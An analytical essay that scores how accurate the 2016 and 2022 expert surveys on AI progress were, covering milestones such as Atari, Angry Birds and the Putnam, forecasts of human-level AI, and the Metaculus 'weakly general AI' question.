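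Even that is probably too much, because the first milestones to resolve are a biased sample. In April 2020, less than four years after the survey, a milestone expected in 2025 could have come early but could not yet be late. Two other game milestones had expected dates before then, so they could have been either. An AI beat leading poker professionals in July 2019, slightly ahead of the forecast. Researchers had also expected AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, by mid-2019, and it had not. Atari was early, poker was roughly on time and Angry Birds was late, which gave no clear reason to change all the other dates.

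### Scoring the 2016 survey

In early 2023 Levermore scored all 32 milestones in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He used the median answers of the respondents who had given dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, but he scored the forecasts at five and a half years because "feasible" means that a lab could do the task within a year. He gave each milestone the highest of the three probabilities it had reached by then, so one with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10%. Milestones that had not yet reached 10% also counted as 10%.

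His published table and final verdicts give the following breakdown.

| Rounded forecast | Items | Met by February 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

His Brier score is 0.21 (6.80 divided by 32). Most of the 6.80 comes from the six items that happened after he gave them a 10% chance, since each adds 0.81.

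The score is therefore very sensitive to single verdicts. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, which he called fairly good, and later changed two verdicts. The StarCraft change made no difference, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The score rose only because he decided that AI could now explain its moves in computer games. Counting the all-games milestone as met would raise the score again, to 0.24. Both of these verdicts are debatable, and together they would bring the researchers' score close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get.

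Levermore worried that rounding down was unfair to the researchers, but it seems to have made little difference. The score is 0.22 if we draw straight lines between each item's three points and read off the probability at five and a half years.

He also tested whether researchers would have done better with earlier or later dates. He reported scores of 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away and 0.29 if every date had been two-thirds as far away. Applying his rounding rule to his published medians gives smaller penalties, about 0.24 and 0.25, but the original dates still score best, so his conclusion that researchers had no strong overall bias holds up.

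It is less clear whether the forecasters knew which milestones would come first. Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the items and got a score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did. But he shuffled only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 items would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21, the same as the actual forecasters.

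### Text ahead, games behind

Levermore's impression was that text generation and coding had advanced faster than researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The straight-line probabilities provide a rough measure of these differences.

| Group | Items | Expected by early 2023 | Met, by Levermore's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Answering questions, writing and coding | 6 | 1.6 | 4 |
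| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |

These groups are small, and anyone choosing them afterwards can do so to make a point. Even so, the difference between games and text is large, and it is the opposite of what the Atari result suggested. A forecaster who concluded in 2020 that AI was ahead of schedule at games would have expected AI to master more games next, and would have had no particular reason to expect a chatbot.

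The shortfall in games depends partly on how results were judged and partly on how much effort labs made. Counting Agent57 as a success would raise the total from one to two. Angry Birds accounts for 0.8 of the 3.3 expected successes, and Levermore thought that no lab had seriously tried it. He guessed that if leading labs had worked on four of the unmet milestones a year earlier (Angry Birds, the twenty-minute milestone, laundry folding and Go with limited practice), they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of them.

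AI's ability to play games has since caught up somewhat with its other abilities. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzle games at least as efficiently as people do. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps, and that Anthropic's later model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June, in about 50 hours. These gains came from large language models and owe little to Agent57's methods.

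### A different count

Zhang and colleagues scored the same survey using full probability curves and an earlier cutoff, 1 January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.92 milestones would be met by then, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. Zhang's team counted two, Atari (met by Agent57) and poker (met by Pluribus). The team's own 2019 survey implied 1.65, with an interval from 0 to 4, and one had been met, again Atari. Neither difference was statistically significant.

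Both milestones from 2016 were reached before the dates by which forecasters had given them a 50% chance. By the team's method of combining forecasts, poker was about two years early and Atari more than 13. Yet fewer milestones had been reached than the forecasts implied. The selection effect that made Atari misleading in April 2020 explains how both can be true, because people noticed the early milestones when they were announced, and there was no announcement to draw attention to those that hadn't been reached.

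The number of milestones counted as met, and so whether progress looks slow or slightly fast, depends heavily on who judges them. Alexander dates three other milestones to 2021: sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, building a 3D scene from a video, and writing simple Python code. Adding poker makes four by the same cutoff, almost exactly the number forecast, and adding Atari makes five.

### Did the 2022 researchers do worse?

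Alexander compared the 2016 median dates with events up to mid-2023 and found six milestones that came sooner than expected and six that came later. Only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% range. In the 2022 survey, by contrast, nine events came earlier than respondents expected and none came on time or late. For eight of the nine, they had put the chance of success by then below 10%.

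The first part of this comparison is unfair to the 2022 panel. The panel's earliest median date for any item was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so any item that had already happened had to count as early and none could yet be late.

The eight surprises are better evidence. If forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of events happen before the date by which forecasters give them a 10% chance of happening. That would be about three of the 32 milestones, even after waiting for all of them to resolve. Eight within a year is far too many for well-calibrated forecasts, although some of these milestones had already been met when the survey went out.

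Alexander also found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did. He considered this slightly better than nothing. With 32 items, a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, so there may well be no real correlation.

The contrast between the two panels also casts doubt on whether the first panel's success showed foresight. Alexander suggests that researchers tend to predict the same wait whenever they are asked. If so, a typical answer of six years means 2022 for the first panel and 2028 for the second. A burst of progress around 2022 would then make the first panel look more accurate than the second without its members having known any more about AI's future.

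### Milestones and the date of human-level AI

Grace hoped that early milestones would help people judge forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that outdo people at every task. This works only if forecasts of early milestones are connected to forecasts of HLMI, and there is little sign that they are.

Among researchers surveyed in 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between when a person expected the milestones and when the same person expected human-level AI. Each person forecast only three milestones, and individual answers are noisy, so Zhang and colleagues could have missed a weak correlation. But if respondents based their long-range forecasts on a general view of how fast AI was progressing, those who expected the milestones sooner should also have expected human-level AI sooner.

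According to Grace and colleagues, the even-chance date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Between those surveys, AI had arguably met the all-games milestone five years ahead of the forecast, but the HLMI date moved by only one year. It then dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for the 32 milestones changed much less. They moved by an average of only one year between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of them moved later.

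Revising the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after Agent57 alone would have been risky, because the new date depends heavily on which milestone is used. The all-games Atari milestone took under four years, about 0.44 of the forecast 8.8 years. Scaling the 45-year HLMI forecast by the same factor would put HLMI around 2036. Angry Birds was forecast to take three years and has now taken more than ten, at least 3.5 times as long. Scaling by that factor would put HLMI after 2170.

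The HLMI forecast is also too unstable to correct by such small adjustments, because it changes far more between two similar wordings of the question than it could with an Atari score. The surveys asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. These two events should happen close together. But in 2016 the date with a 50% chance was 2138 for occupations, 77 years later than for tasks, and in 2023 it was 2116, still 69 years later. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

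*Hurtling through 2026* takes a cautious view of the same problem, even though it has stronger evidence than one game. Its author made ten forecasts in January 2026 and found by August that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but saw no need to mechanically raise the odds of the most extreme outcomes. One reason is that people choose milestones partly because they are easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Atari is an extreme case, since every game comes with its own score. Organizing a wedding has no such score, and the author judged that AI was very clearly far from being able to do it alone.

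### The order researchers expected

Four items from the 2016 survey show what researchers got right and wrong about the order of advances. The waits below are the averaged forecasts that Grace and colleagues published.

| Milestone | Expected wait | Expected date | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds | 3.0 years | Mid-2019 | No known public success |
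| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 years | Early 2025 | Probably met by March 2020 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 years | Early 2050 | Met |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 43.4 years | Late 2059 | Met, or feasible for a leading lab |

AI had still not beaten Angry Birds when Alexander wrote in June 2023, and there seems to be no record of a later win. This is weak evidence that the game is hard, because a lab would gain almost nothing by trying. A modern lab could very probably beat it within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires.

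The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, while the best human entrant had scored 90. The model worked on the problems after the contest and used a lot of computing, but the survey item allowed both. AI systems have also done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. They won gold in 2025, though all failed the hardest problem, and in July 2026 several earned perfect scores of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence.

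For the item on research, an AI must prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and it must come up with the theorems itself rather than only solve set problems. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

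Several people told the Planned Obsolescence author that they didn't think AI could explain its work well enough to write the paper. Poor writing matters for the author's own forecast, which was about writing a publishable paper from scratch, but not for the survey item, which is about proving theorems. The words "autonomously" and "generating the theorems" are more open to dispute, because people chose many of the questions that AI has answered. But posing a new theorem is a smaller step than proving an important old one, and a leading lab could surely build a system that does both within a year.

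Apart from Angry Birds, these milestones arrived in the order that researchers expected, but much closer together. Researchers expected a gap of 25 years between Atari and the Putnam, but it was less than six. They expected almost 35 years between Atari and publishable theorems, and the gap was about six and a half.

Some respondents allowed for this, though the averages don't show it. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems within ten years, or by 2026, so the typical researcher did not rule out what happened. For the Putnam, the median date for a 10% chance was 15 years away, in 2031, and AI succeeded well before even then.

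The 2022 panel's record also looks better when mathematics is included. Its median date was 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for publishable theorems, compared with 2051 and 2066 in the 2016 survey. The panel's dates were still too late, but they were much closer. Alexander could not have known this in 2023, when neither milestone had been met. In the 2023 survey, the averaged forecast was still 22 years for publishable theorems and 27 for long-standing unsolved problems, so even after rapid progress in language models, most researchers did not expect what followed in mathematics.

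### Montezuma's Revenge and "weakly general" AI

Atari still affects one of the best-known forecasts of general AI. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened on 18 January 2020, two months before DeepMind published Agent57. It requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| Condition | Required standard |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text, of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize |
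| Common sense | At least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to |
| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| Atari | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play |

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its answers and report its progress in the game, so a developer can't simply bundle four specialized programs together. Under the Metaculus (2023) rules, either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers is enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

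The Atari condition differs from both survey milestones. It involves only one game, doesn't require beating a human score, and allows 300 times as much play as the twenty-minute milestone. It is still demanding for an agent that learns from scratch. One hundred hours is 21.6 million frames, while the exploration agent that Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues built in 2016 needed up to 50 million to get through 15 of the 24 rooms. Agent57 could not have satisfied the question anyway, because it can't hold a conversation or take an exam.

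In mid-2026 the question was still open on Metaculus, and the median estimate from about 1,800 forecasters was 3 September 2027. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

Critics think the forecasted event has already taken place. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on testing OpenAI's computer-using agent, argues that GPT-3 and Agent57 together met the spirit of the question in 2020, and that the requirement to learn one old game, Montezuma's Revenge, is what keeps it open. The argument is weak as it stands because GPT-3 and Agent57 were separate systems, and the question is meant to be about a single system with both kinds of ability.

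The case for the game condition is that it is the only part of the question that requires an AI to act, notice what happened and improve with practice. The other three conditions test language or written reasoning. Current language models are poor at this kind of fast play, so the condition still tests a real weakness.

It may not be the only obstacle. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. On a strict reading, a lab would need to train a special model without the exams in its data, just to show that it could pass a test that existing models pass easily. One highly ranked forecaster whom Alexander quotes was more worried about whether any AI would go through all these tests than about whether one could. The survey's word "feasible" was meant to avoid this problem, but the Metaculus question reintroduces it.

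Recent movements in the forecasts suggest that the exact criteria of the questions now matter more than general progress. Metaculus has a harder companion question about general AI, which requires a system to give expert-level answers, write programs and assemble a Lego set. Alexander noticed in 2023 that the estimates for the two questions had risen and fallen more or less together, and inferred that both were following AI progress as a whole, but they have since diverged.

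| Question | Estimate in October 2025 | Estimate in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 |

Forecasters moved their date for the harder question more than two and a half years closer, but moved their date for the easier one by only six weeks. They evidently thought that AI was advancing quickly, but a question with four conditions resolves only when a system meets all four, so its date can barely change even as three of them become trivial.

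Metaculus should keep the Montezuma's Revenge condition, because people have been forecasting under those rules since 2020 and a change would make their earlier estimates meaningless. But the estimate is a date for passing a particular set of tests, including a 1984 video game that few labs have any reason to attempt. Anyone who quotes the estimate as the expected arrival of general AI is mostly quoting a guess about when someone will attempt that game.
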